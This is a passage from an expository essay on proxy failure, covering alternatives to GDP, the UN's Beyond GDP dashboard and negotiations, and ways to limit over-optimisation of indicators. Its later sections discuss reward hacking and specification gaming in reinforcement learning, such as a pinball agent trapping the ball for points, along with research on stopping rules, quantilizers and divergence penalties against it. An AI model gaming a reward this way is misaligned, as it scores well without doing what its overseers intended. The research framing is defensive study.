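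If a shortfall in health carried a penalty of 10 per cent, the $22,500 would become $20,250. A rise in income of about 11 per cent would offset the penalty, so it isn't a floor for health either. The index, as the UN group describes it, also doesn't reward a country for exceeding the benchmark. The group criticised GDP because it kept rising in Northern America while healthy life expectancy stalled and then fell. That fall wouldn't have changed this index as long as healthy life expectancy stayed above the benchmark.

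The failure to agree is striking because the index had supporters in central roles. Lustig co-chaired the group, Graham was its chief editor, and Decerf and Fleurbaey advised it.

*Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposes "gross national sustainable development", which would combine an improved GDP with an index of household living standards (World Economic Forum, 2026). *Using Subjective Well-being as a Headline Indicator in Dashboards* (Burger, Courchesne and colleagues, 2026) would instead use people's own assessments of their well-being. The IMF's *The search continues for a better gauge of prosperity than GDP alone* (2021) had already objected that life satisfaction, like GDP, gives only a partial picture.

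Fleurbaey doesn't expect people to converge on one index, because they disagree about justice. A utilitarian might average everyone's life satisfaction, while an egalitarian would look at the worst off. One simple libertarian measure divides a person's income after taxes and benefits by her income before them. Where the middle class pays the highest share of its income in tax, this measure ranks it as worse off than the poor, so an egalitarian wouldn't accept the measure as a summary of how the country is doing.

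He therefore proposes four headline numbers, one for each major school of thought, each with a dashboard showing what went into it. This gives up part of the advantage of a single number, because when the four disagree, a minister must again decide whether the country is better off. She would at least know which moral question the answer depends on.

### The price of a year of life

The economist Martin Ravallion called measures like the HDI "mashup indices" and, as Jones and Klenow report, criticised them as arbitrary. He objects that a fixed formula contains trade-offs its users would reject if they saw them. One can test this by working out how much extra income would offset the loss of a year of life in the formula.

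If life expectancy falls from 60 to 59 in a country with an income of $1,000 a head, its health score drops from 40/65 to 39/65. The HDI stays the same if the income score rises by a factor of 40/39. The UN Development Programme sets the bottom of the income scale at $100, so income has to rise to about $1,061. In a country with an income of $50,000 a head and a life expectancy of 80, income would have to rise to about $55,550 to offset the loss of one year.

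| | Poor country | Rich country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Income per head | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Life expectancy | 60 | 80 |
| Extra yearly income that offsets one year of life, geometric mean | $61 | $5,550 |
| The same, arithmetic mean | $107 | $5,360 |

So the HDI values a year of life about 90 times as highly in the rich country. Some difference is expected, since people with little money can't give up much of it for health. But the poor country's year is also worth less as a share of income, 6 per cent against 11. The bottom row, which uses the same scales with an arithmetic mean and an upper limit of $75,000 on income, shows that the geometric mean lowers the value of a year of life in the poor country. The programme adopted the geometric mean to protect countries' weakest dimensions, but the poor country's weakest dimension is income, so raising it adds more to the index. In a still poorer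 country, with an income of $110, the HDI would value a year of life at 27 cents of annual income.

Defenders of indices can reply that decisions made without an index still put a price on life. A health minister who turns down a vaccination programme to pay for a road has put some value on the lives the programme would have saved, whether she worked it out or not. With an index, anyone can do the calculation above and complain, but most readers won't see from three equal weights that a year of life is being valued at $61. The Stiglitz commission accepted that designers usually publish their weights, but objected that "their normative implications are seldom made explicit or justified".

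Jones and Klenow reply that the weights should come from economic theory instead of convention. This is an improvement, because someone who dislikes a trade-off can then say which assumption is wrong. But the difficulty remains in their own results. In the poorest countries, their main method puts so little value on a year of life that living for 50 years instead of 80 makes surprisingly little difference to welfare, a result they say seems extreme. They could have asked instead how much consumption in the poor country would have to rise to bring welfare up to the American level. The missing years would then count at their American value, and the difference would be large. The theory permits both questions, so someone still has to choose between them.

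### What a better number still omits

A composite index can include many features and still be a proxy. Jones and Klenow count illness only to the extent that it shortens lives, and they leave out any direct benefit from the natural environment, public safety or political freedom. *Air quality in welfare accounting* extends their approach to air pollution and finds that leaving out environmental aspects can substantially overstate or understate a country's relative welfare.

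Blanchet and Fleurbaey think that equivalent income fits well with the national accounts, but that an overall measure of sustainability is much more problematic. To include sustainability, statisticians would need to project the future, which goes far beyond what they do now. In the valley whose forest was cut down, statisticians could ask residents how much income they would give up for somewhere to walk, but they couldn't learn from the same survey how many floods the trees would have prevented over the next fifty years.

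An index should be judged against GDP, however, and one that omits less should usually do less harm. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a website with four equally important quantities, the best feasible total was 20, and maximising a proxy that counted two of them gave 14.1. A proxy that counted three would give 17.3, which cuts the loss by more than half. The fourth quantity would still fall to zero. That may be tolerable if the fourth quantity is the diversity of the website's recommendations, but not if a national index omits drinking water, which no amount of income or schooling can replace.

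## The case for several indicators with minimum levels

People who prefer a dashboard to an index argue that no gain elsewhere can compensate for some losses, such as the loss of safe drinking water. If they are right, an index that adds everything up can rise while something irreplaceable disappears. They conclude that governments should publish the important features separately, so that losses are visible, and set minimum levels for some of them that no gain elsewhere can justify breaching.

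### Losses that nothing else makes good

Economists have argued about this most fully in the case of nature. Under *weak sustainability*, a country only has to keep its total wealth from shrinking, so it may use up forests and fisheries if it builds enough machines and schools in their place. Supporters of *strong sustainability* reply that some natural assets have no substitute. Herman Daly pointed out that fishing boats are of little use once the fish have gone. Yet if the fleet grows enough as the fish disappear, a total that adds boats and fish at their prices may still rise.

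The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP uses the phrase "sustainability mirage" for cases where growth in other kinds of capital hides damage to nature. The valley that felled its forest could be such a case. Replacing trees worth 150,000 crowns with machines worth 200,000 would raise its total capital by 50,000 crowns, even if the forest had been its only protection against floods.

The group doesn't fully commit to strong sustainability. It wants statisticians to explore *shadow prices* for environmental assets, which are estimates of an asset's value to society when its market price is missing or misleading. With these prices, statisticians could add the value of forests to the value of factories. The group also wants separate indicators for *planetary boundaries*, the environmental limits within which scientists think humanity can live safely, so that a breach isn't lost in the total.

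The economist Kate Raworth combined limits of this kind with social minimums in a diagram shaped like a doughnut. The inner ring, the social foundation, sets minimum levels for things such as food, health and education. The outer ring, the ecological ceiling, limits pressures such as greenhouse gases. A society should stay between the rings on every item, and a high income doesn't make up for a shortage of water. *Doughnut of Social and Planetary Boundaries Monitors a World Out of Balance* recently renewed the framework, according to Atiq and Bizikova of the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

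People can accept these arguments and still want an index. The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* agrees that health, education and the environment are often limiting factors and that simple weighted averages can hide weaknesses, but it recommends an index with a better formula. A designer could even make the index drop to zero whenever a country misses a minimum level. The remaining disagreement is about how to weigh income against health once a country meets the minimums. An index sets that trade-off in advance, while a dashboard leaves it to the decision-maker.

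### Paired indicators and guardrails

Managers have a more practical reason to use several indicators, because they can often guess what harm a target will do. In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, advised them to pair an indicator with another that measures its likely side effect. If a manager tracks only the amount of stock in the warehouse, her staff may cut it until customers can't get what they order, so she should also track how often items run out.

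In the insurance office that Kerr described, counting complaints led staff to overpay claims. The office could have paired the complaint count with a regular audit of paid claims, which would have shown the overpayments. But pairing indicators works only if somebody foresees the side effect.

Companies that test changes to their websites use *guardrail metrics* in much the same way. A company shows the new version to a random group of users and the old version to the others. It may want to raise purchases per visitor, but it also measures loading times, crashes and cancelled subscriptions. If any of these gets worse by more than a set amount, the company doesn't release the new version, however much purchases rise.

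The test has to be large enough to detect the harm. Suppose the company will accept an increase in cancellations of up to 1 per cent, and the test finds an increase of 0.5 per cent with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 2.5 per cent. The company would release the new version if it blocks releases only on proof of harm, but it would continue the test if it requires proof of safety.

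A limit on each change also doesn't limit their total effect. Twenty releases that each raise cancellations by 0.5 per cent will together raise them by more than 10 per cent, and none of them breaches the guardrail. To prevent this, the company needs to compare every new version with a fixed floor.

### Floors in a three-feature example

In Neth's two-feature example, an optimiser gave up all the beauty for a little more happiness. Adding a third feature helps show what minimum levels can and can't do. The arithmetic here is this reference's, not Neth's.

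Let x be income, y health and z clean rivers. True utility is u = x + y + z, no feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 30

The proxy is income, x, alone. Without floors, the optimiser reduces y and z to zero, but each still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the resources. That leaves 28 for income, and 2ˣ = 28 gives x = 4.81. With a floor of 3, health uses 2³ = 8, which leaves 21 for income and lowers x to 4.39.

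| Floors | x | y | z | True utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.81 | 0 | 0 | 4.81 |
| y at least 3 | 4.39 | 3 | 0 | 7.39 |
| y and z at least 3 | 3.81 | 3 | 3 | 9.81 |
| Best feasible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 9.97 |

The floor for health reduces income by 0.42 units and prevents a loss of 3 units of health. With both floors, true utility is within 0.16 of the best possible, although the optimiser still maximises only income.

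But a floor protects only what somebody measures. The optimiser reduces the unmeasured rivers to zero in both the first and second rows. A different floor for health can't solve this, because even the best one, about 3.86, brings true utility to only 7.72.

Maximising an index that weights income and health equally also gives a true utility of 7.72. But if its designers mistakenly give health a fifth of the weight of income, the optimiser settles at x = 4.60 and y = 2.27, where true utility is 6.87, lower than with a floor of 3. Floors are therefore useful when people can agree on a tolerable minimum for health but not on how much income a unit of health is worth.

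They still have to choose sensible levels. If they set both floors at 3.8, little is left for income and true utility drops to 8.70. Floors of 4 would use 32, which is more than the limit allows. A poor country may be unable to meet all its floors at once. It then has to decide which shortfall is worst, which is the kind of comparison the floors were supposed to make unnecessary.

### The UN's 31 indicators

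The UN expert group's dashboard has four components.

| Component | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Foundational principles: peace, human rights and respect for the planet | 5 | deaths in conflict, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, safe drinking water |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | wealth share of the richest 1 per cent, poverty, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
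| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | stock of buildings and machines, trust in other people, environmental assets |

The group looked for indicators that are relevant to policy, easy to understand and measured by internationally agreed methods. It preferred those that statisticians publish regularly for a large share of the world's population and that allow comparisons between countries and between groups within them. Close to half of the indicators it chose come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030, so many governments already collect the data.

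These rules make the dashboard easier to adopt, but they also favour what statisticians already measure, which is how features come to be left out. The group tried to compensate by including some less established indicators and marking the gaps.

The group also decided to include only outcomes, leaving out what it calls "enablers", such as research and state capacity, to keep the dashboard easy to interpret. A government can spend more on schools without any child reading better, so the dashboard measures the proportion of children who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics. The disadvantage is that a minister can't tell from a bad outcome what to change. The group doesn't apply the rule strictly. One indicator is the share of rural people who live within two kilometres of an all-season road, although people rarely value a road for its own sake.

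In the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026), António Guterres calls for metrics that match people's goals, "not proxy measures that obscure or hide the challenges our world is facing". Yet many of the dashboard's 31 indicators are likely to serve as proxies. The homicide rate represents crime, although the group acknowledges that theft may be more common than violence in many places. The share of young people who are neither working nor studying represents human capital. Loneliness represents social cohesion, although the group says cohesion is more complex than loneliness alone. A dashboard reduces the harm from a bad proxy if another indicator captures what the first one misses, but this isn't guaranteed.

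The UN expert group writes that torture, forced disappearances, extrajudicial killings and crimes against humanity "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and asks for commitments, qualitative monitoring and strong institutional safeguards in addition to a dashboard. One reason to agree is that a government that tortures prisoners usually controls the prison records, so a lower count may only mean that it is hiding more cases. A count could also make a government look successful for torturing fewer people than last year, even though the only acceptable number is zero.

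The dashboard emphasizes separate features but sets few minimum levels. Its poverty indicators count people who fall below a minimum, and the group says that national poverty lines shouldn't be lower than the societal poverty lines it suggests for comparing countries. But the dashboard sets no maximum for emissions and no minimum for the state of wildlife, and it leaves for later the question of how much of each kind of capital a country needs to sustain well-being. A government that adopted all 31 indicators could therefore let most of them get worse without breaching a limit.

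### What critics say about dashboards

A dashboard gives an overall verdict only when all its indicators agree, which they hardly ever will. If 31 indicators were independent and each equally likely to favour either of two countries, the chance of all 31 favouring the same country would be about one in a billion. Real indicators tend to be correlated, which makes agreement more likely, but most comparisons would still be mixed.

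Supporters can reply that many decisions don't require an overall judgement. If a government learns that a fifth of its people have no safe water, it knows enough to start laying pipes. Minimum levels also leave a minister fewer options to weigh, because she can first discard every budget that breaches one. She must still make an overall judgement about the rest, as Fleurbaey points out.

Separate averages also don't show whether the same people suffer several deprivations. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 20 lack schooling, 20 lack safe water and 20 lack enough food. The dashboard looks the same whether 20 people lack all three or 60 people lack one each. Alkire, Evans and Foster propose adding a few measures that count each person's deprivations. The UN expert group includes one, the multidimensional poverty index. These counts apply minimum levels to individuals, so someone who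 lacks safe water is counted as lacking it, however well they eat.

A long list also makes it easy for a government to choose the indicators that suit it. Even in a bad year, a few of the 31 will probably have improved, and a minister can talk about those. Governments may also adapt the dashboard to national priorities, which gives them some influence over what people see. To limit this, the group wants the UN to assess all countries every year within the same framework. Governments would have to publish each indicator's trend, known limitations and any change of method. The group also asks universities and civil society to do their own analysis where a government may have a conflict of interest.

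These rules don't stop a government from choosing whom to help. Suppose the poverty line is 100 crowns a week, ten people live on 95 crowns and ten on 50, and the government has 50 crowns a week to give away. If it gives 5 crowns to each of the people on 95, it halves the number of poor people. If it gives all 50 crowns to one of the poorest, the number falls by only one. A government judged by how many people are below a floor can therefore get a better result by neglecting those furthest below it, unless another indicator measures how poor they are.

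### Why attention returns to GDP

Many critics expect officials to find 31 indicators confusing and return to GDP. Before the group's final report, Bizikova warned that too many indicators could make a dashboard hard to use for anyone outside a small circle of decision makers and committed readers. She recommended placing a few headline indicators next to GDP. The United Nations University argues that international indicators are so numerous and fragmented that they often become secondary priorities and fail to steer decisions. In their review of articles about the group's report, Bizikova and Adhikari found that the most common recommendation was to develop one or more headline indicators, although some authors thought a single figure would defeat the purpose.

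Enrico Giovannini belonged to the group that proposed the dashboard, but an article he co-wrote leads with a single index. *Measuring the Right Things Reveals a Stronger Europe* (Brosio and Giovannini, 2026) uses the index to dispute the common belief that Europe is falling behind. GDP per head rose by 25 per cent in the United States between 2010 and 2023 and by 17 per cent in the European Union, but the index, a measure of well-being from the European Commission's research centre, rose by 9.5 points in the EU and only 1.2 in the United States. The article also recommends the dashboard.

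GDP owes its position partly to its simplicity, but the UN expert group also blames its place in laws, finance and routine policymaking, and weak political incentives to change. International lenders still use measures based on GDP to classify countries and decide which ones qualify for cheap loans. A government that needs such a loan will watch GDP whatever its own dashboard contains. To change what officials pay attention to, governments and lenders would have to change the rules for budgets and loans as well as publish new figures.

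### Late data and missing features

Officials also pay attention to GDP because it is published every quarter. Average delays for several of the dashboard's indicators are between two and four years, and some are longer. In early 2026 the latest figures for healthy life expectancy were from 2021, those for babies' birth weight were from 2020, and those for fine particles in city air were from 2019. Only 26 per cent of countries ask people whether they feel safe walking alone after dark, and only 18 per cent have data on satisfaction with public services.

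A website can withdraw a harmful change within days because its guardrail metrics are available immediately, but a government that discovers in 2026 that air pollution passed its limit in 2019 is too late to prevent the breach. The group wants figures at least once a year and says that countries can start with whatever indicators they already have. Delay matters less for some features than for others. Speaking at an event in July 2026, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme contrasted safety in the street, which people experience from day to day, with natural capital and climate, which change over decades. Late figures are easier to tolerate for forests than for street crime, unless a forest is close to a point from which it can't recover.

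The group acknowledges that existing indicators don't fully capture mental health or the benefits and risks of digital technology, and that the dashboard has no comprehensive measure of the harm one country does to another. A country could therefore clean up its own air by closing its steelworks and importing steel from a country with dirtier ones. As with the rivers in the worked example, a minimum level for a different feature can't protect the other country's air. The group recommends revising the list regularly, but this helps only after somebody has noticed what is missing.

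### Governments that use dashboards

The United Kingdom has measured national well-being for about 15 years and now reports on 59 indicators, including renewable energy, voter turnout and life satisfaction. At the July event, according to a transcript from the United Nations, the British official Grace Wood said that well-being measures are part of the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on assessing spending and policies. When the moderator asked for a successful example, Wood described a 2023 revision of the indicators, which followed a decision after the pandemic to pay more attention to inequality, including the gender pay gap and unpaid care. Her example shows that a government can notice what its indicators leave out and add it, but it doesn't show that the indicators changed a spending decision.

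Wood also said that Britain sees its well-being indicators as part of understanding what contributes to growth. That may persuade a finance ministry to read them, but it also risks reducing health and safety to their contribution to GDP, when the dashboard was meant to make them count in their own right.

Mexico is at an earlier stage. IISD also reports that Mexico's representative, Rodolfo Reta Haddad, said the country had linked existing national data to 21 of the group's 31 indicators. The country could therefore supply about two-thirds of the dashboard, but that is little evidence of whether ministers use it. When the moderator asked how such measures had guided policy, Reta Haddad mentioned public consultations and a plan for around 20,000 football centres, but he didn't connect the plan to any of the indicators.

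The UN expert group thinks that dashboards have a lasting effect when governments build them into budgets and everyday administration. It cites New Zealand's and Ireland's well-being budgets and Italy's use of well-being indicators in budget planning. These cases make the idea plausible, but the group chose them as successes and doesn't estimate how much any of these governments changed its spending as a result. It also concedes that earlier efforts to move beyond GDP have had limited political influence.

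IISD has worked on similar measures with governments in countries including Indonesia, Ethiopia, and Trinidad and Tobago. From this work, Bizikova, Wagner and Adhikari conclude that statistical offices can assemble the data for many indicators, but that getting governments to use them in policy and budgets is harder. To find out whether a dashboard changes decisions, researchers would need to compare the budgets of similar governments with and without one, or trace spending choices to particular indicators. Testimony from officials who run a dashboard is weak evidence, because they may credit it with decisions that ministers would have made anyway.

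### The UN negotiations

UN members began formal talks on the group's proposals in May 2026, guided by Spain and Guyana as *co-facilitators*. In July, Spain invited contributions to an "Elements Paper", a document setting out the main points for negotiation. Governments, researchers and other organisations sent more than 160 contributions, and member states received the finished paper on 4 September.

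In its summary of the paper, the United Nations (2026) describes an emerging approach with a limited set of internationally comparable indicators, to which countries could add their own. Governments would keep political control, and national statistical offices would do the technical work. Some want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single composite index. The expert group had failed to agree on this four months earlier. The summary's main points don't include minimum levels for any indicator.

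The talks resumed on 10 November 2026, with Malaysia now working alongside Spain. Their published plan starts with thematic discussions and leads to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Such resolutions generally don't bind governments, so even if members agree on a dashboard, each country would still have to decide whether to set a minimum level for any of its indicators.

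## The case for limiting how hard an indicator is pursued

In the three-feature example, a floor for health did nothing to protect the unmeasured rivers. People who want to limit how hard anyone pursues an indicator believe that no list of features is ever complete. They argue that weaker optimisation pressure also protects features nobody has named.

In the same example, suppose income, health and clean rivers all start at 3, which together uses 24 of the 30 units of resources. An office that cares only about income can use the other 6 units to raise it to 3.81. If it stops there, true utility is 9.81, the same as with floors of 3 for both health and rivers. The office doesn't have to set any floors or know that the rivers matter to get this result. If it keeps raising income, it will take resources from health and rivers until both reach zero and true utility falls to 4.81.

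Early gains in an indicator often come from using up slack, and later ones from sacrificing something else that people value. Evaluators can protect that other thing, even without knowing what it is, by forgoing some of the indicator's possible gains. They can do this in several ways, each of which requires them to know something different.

### Weak bonuses

An employer can limit how hard workers pursue an indicator by tying less of their pay to it. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, which models a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. They wanted to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores.

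In a simple version of the model, a teacher puts effort x into material on the yearly test and effort y into everything else. A unit of x is worth p to the town and a unit of y is worth v. The town can measure only x, so it pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of b per unit of x. The teacher likes her job enough to do 2 units of each kind of work without a bonus. Changing that balance has a cost to her:

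cost = ½(x − 2)² + ½(y − 2)² + k(x − 2)(y − 2)

Here k is between 0 and 1. The higher k is, the more tiring one kind of work makes the other. We can derive the best bonus in four steps.

1. The teacher increases x until a little more effort would cost her as much as the bonus pays. She does y only up to the point where more of it would start to cost her something. This gives x = 2 + b/(1 − k²) and y = 2 − kb/(1 − k²).
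2. Each extra unit of tested work therefore displaces k units of untested work.
3. The town gains p from the extra unit and loses kv, so the net gain is p − kv.
4. The town must offer a high enough wage for the teacher to accept the job, so in effect it pays for her effort and for the risk that bad luck lowers her bonus. Taking these costs into account, the best bonus is

b = (p − kv) / (1 + ρ(1 − k²))

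where ρ is the teacher's dislike of risk multiplied by the variance of the luck in the marks. The table uses p = 1 and k = 0.5.

| Value of untested work (v) | Best bonus, no luck in the marks | Best bonus, ρ = 4/3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If untested work is worth as much as tested work and luck plays no part, a bonus of 0.5 raises the value of the teacher's work, minus its cost, from 4.00 to 4.17. A bonus of 1 raises the marks further, but the net value falls back to 4.00.

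Holmström and Milgrom also proved a stronger result. Suppose the teacher cares only about how much she works in total, and is happy to do a certain amount without extra pay. Suppose also that her teaching is worthless if she leaves out the untested part altogether. With a fixed wage, she is willing to divide her time as the town wishes. With any bonus, she does best by spending all her time on tested material. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the marks are perfectly accurate and she doesn't mind risk.

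A town can use this argument without knowing exactly what the untested work is, but it needs at least a rough idea of k and v to set the bonus. k can be negative. For example, if good history lessons make pupils easier to teach in mathematics, a bonus for mathematics marks also encourages good history teaching. With k = −0.5 and v = 1, the best bonus when luck plays no part rises to 1.5. The argument for fixed pay also depends on the teacher doing useful work without a bonus.

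John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, report that economists have repeatedly concluded that the less accurate a proxy is, the weaker the rewards tied to it should be. Their example is the Lincoln Electric Company, which paid its typists for each keystroke. Some typists apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

They also attribute how common fixed wages are to the risk of proxy failure. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because economists have often inferred that a pay scheme is best from its use by companies. That inference depends on competition eliminating companies with bad schemes. A town's schools face much less competition, so they could keep a bad pay scheme for decades, whether its bonuses were too strong or too weak.

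### Stopping in time

An evaluator can also build the best proxy she can, pursue it at full strength until the target starts to get worse, and then stop and look for a better one. Neth calls his version of this approach "chill optimization". The evaluator doesn't have to measure the target or know how much each feature matters, but she does have to know whether the target is getting better or worse.

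In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an evaluator who starts with 3 of each and stops when the spare resources run out and beauty starts to fall comes within 0.06 of the best feasible state. But if she doesn't notice the fall until beauty has dropped to 2, she has lost the whole gain.

Neth acknowledges that people may find it hard to know whether the target is rising or falling, especially if the effects are delayed. Even when they can see that things are getting worse, pursuing the proxy may not be the cause. A school's results might decline because a local factory closed, even though its new timetable was helping, and the town would then be dropping a useful timetable. If the target falls from the first step, stopping limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. Laws or institutions may also require people to continue after they have noticed the harm.

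*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule for evaluators who can't observe the target at all. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher numerical reward, which serves as the proxy. The paper describes a program's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so that every possible behaviour is a point inside a many-sided solid. The proxy and the target are directions in which to move within that solid, and the angle between them shows how bad the proxy is, as in Braganza's simulations.

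At first, training can move the behaviour straight in the proxy's direction, which also improves the target if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the behaviour reaches a face of the solid, a limit on what is possible, it has to slide along that face, and the reward rises more slowly.

Suppose the path now makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, and the evaluator knows that the target's direction is within an angle θ of the proxy's. In the worst case, the target's direction is φ + θ away from the path. The next step is sure to improve the target only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Since cos φ is the current rate of gain in the proxy as a fraction of the steepest possible rate, the evaluator should stop when

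current rate of gain / steepest possible rate < sin θ

For example, if the proxy could be up to 30 degrees off, she should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half the steepest rate.

The rule also works for happiness and beauty. True utility weights both equally, so its direction is 45 degrees from the direction of happiness alone, and sin 45° is about 0.71. Happiness rises at the steepest rate while there are spare resources. When they run out, the rate drops at once to 0.55 of the steepest. This is below 0.71, so an evaluator following the rule stops there, with true utility at 6.58. If she wrongly believed that the proxy was at most 10 degrees off, she would continue until happiness was 4.09 and beauty 1.58. True utility would then be 5.67, which is lower than at the start.

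The evaluator therefore has to know how wrong her proxy could be. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this from expert judgements of the target, which may be expensive, or from the way the proxy was built. An estimate that is too high only stops the process too soon, but one that is too low can allow as much harm as having no rule at all.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without it, the target rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, a share that depends on the worlds and proxies they sampled. With the rule, the target never fell, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss is this large because the rule stops as soon as any target within the angle might get worse, even if most would still be improving. They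 recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding proxy failure is essential.

### Choosing at random among good options

A third method, which comes with a proof, protects features that nobody has measured or even thought of. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed it for computer programs. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a program that is instructed to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

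Taylor's *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution, such as the plans that ordinary head teachers would draw up, weighted by how likely each plan is in practice. It ranks the plans by the proxy, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. If q is 1, it imitates the head teachers, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that always picks the plan with the highest score.

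Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The kept plans originally had a total probability of q. Scaling them up so that they add up to 1 multiplies each probability by 1/q, and all the other plans drop to zero, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be any cost of the plan that is never negative. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a) / q = (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

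The proof holds whatever the cost is and whether or not anyone can measure it. For q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and one of them would do hidden damage worth 500 points. If the town picks a plan at random, the expected damage is 0.5 points. If the harmful plan also has the highest score, a maximiser always picks it and does 500 points of damage. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 plans, so it has a 1 per cent chance of picking the harmful one, and the expected damage is 5 points. This is ten times the expected damage from picking among all the plans, so no one could prove a bound tighter than tenfold without knowing more about the damage the plans might do.

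The table shows how to choose q when the plans' measured benefits are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average hidden harm is 1 point.

| Share kept (q) | Average measured benefit | Highest possible expected hidden cost | Guaranteed net benefit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00 | 0.0 | 1 | −1.0 |
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 0.20 | 14.0 | 5 | 9.0 |
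| 0.10 | 17.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 100 | −73.3 |

The guarantee is best when the indicator is pursued moderately hard. It is also a worst-case limit, which the actual harm reaches only if all the harmful plans are among the highest-scoring ones.

The evaluator has to know of a source of plans whose average hidden harm she can accept. If ordinary plans carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, the bound for q = 0.1 allows a risk of 20 per cent. The quantilizer also can't help much if plans can score well only by doing harm, because then all the plans it keeps are harmful.

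The bound also weakens when harm builds up over several choices. Suppose losing history teaching for one year does little damage, but losing it for three years running ends the subject at a school. If 5 per cent of each year's ordinary plans cut history, and each year's choice is independent, the chance of three cuts in a row is 0.0125 per cent. If those plans all score in the top tenth, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each year will cut history half the time, and the chance of three cuts rises to 12.5 per cent, 1,000 times the original risk. To keep the tenfold bound, the town would have to rank complete three-year plans and choose once.

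*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when a proxy leaves out benefits as well as costs. If the hidden benefits are bounded, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee. If they are unbounded but the hidden costs are bounded, either imitation or full maximisation gives a better one. If both are unbounded, only imitation has any guarantee. The case for quantilizers therefore depends on the belief that proxies mostly err by overrating options.

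Carey also compared the methods in three simulated tasks. The proxies were how far right a car had moved, how far forward a hopping robot leaned, and the score in a pinball game where the player could trap the ball to collect points. In all three, the maximiser earned a high proxy score but did badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat simple imitation for the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The guarantee applied only in the pinball game, so the experiments give the theory only modest support.

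### Staying close to behaviour where the proxy works

Taylor's bound assumes nothing about how good the proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) obtains a different guarantee by assuming that the proxy and the target are correlated under some trusted behaviour. In machine learning, *reward hacking* means scoring well on the reward without doing the intended task. The paper counts a case as reward hacking if pursuing the correlated proxy leads to worse results than the trusted behaviour did.

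Their guarantee depends on how far the new behaviour departs from the trusted behaviour. They measure this by the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average squared difference between the new and old probabilities, each taken as a fraction of the old one. For a single choice, if r is the correlation, then

gain in target ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. To see why, split the proxy into a part that follows the target and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it under the trusted behaviour. The remainder has a variance of 1 − r². New behaviour can raise the proxy through the remainder alone, but only by as much as the square root in the formula. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the target.

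For a quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q by proxy score, χ² is 1/q − 1. If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy is normally distributed, keeping the top half guarantees a gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations in the target, and keeping the top quarter guarantees 0.29. At the top tenth, the lower limit is −0.06, so a gain is no longer guaranteed, and at the top hundredth the limit is −4.1. These are worst cases; if the proxy and the target follow a joint normal distribution, keeping the top tenth raises the target by 1.4 standard deviations.

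Developers who train chatbots on human ratings already penalise the program for departing from its earlier behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan report that a penalty based on χ² divergence prevented reward hacking better than the measure of distance those developers use in four settings, including chatbot training. To use their guarantee, an evaluator has to know how strongly the indicator correlates with the target under the trusted behaviour. She can estimate this only if she can measure the target at least occasionally.

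### Changing the proxy

If a proxy is reliable only for a while, another option is to replace it before it fails. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a rule for this based on each feature's sensitivity, which is how much true utility it adds for the resources it uses. At each stage, the proxy should include only the most and least sensitive features, while the others stay constant. Pursuing the proxy then moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most.

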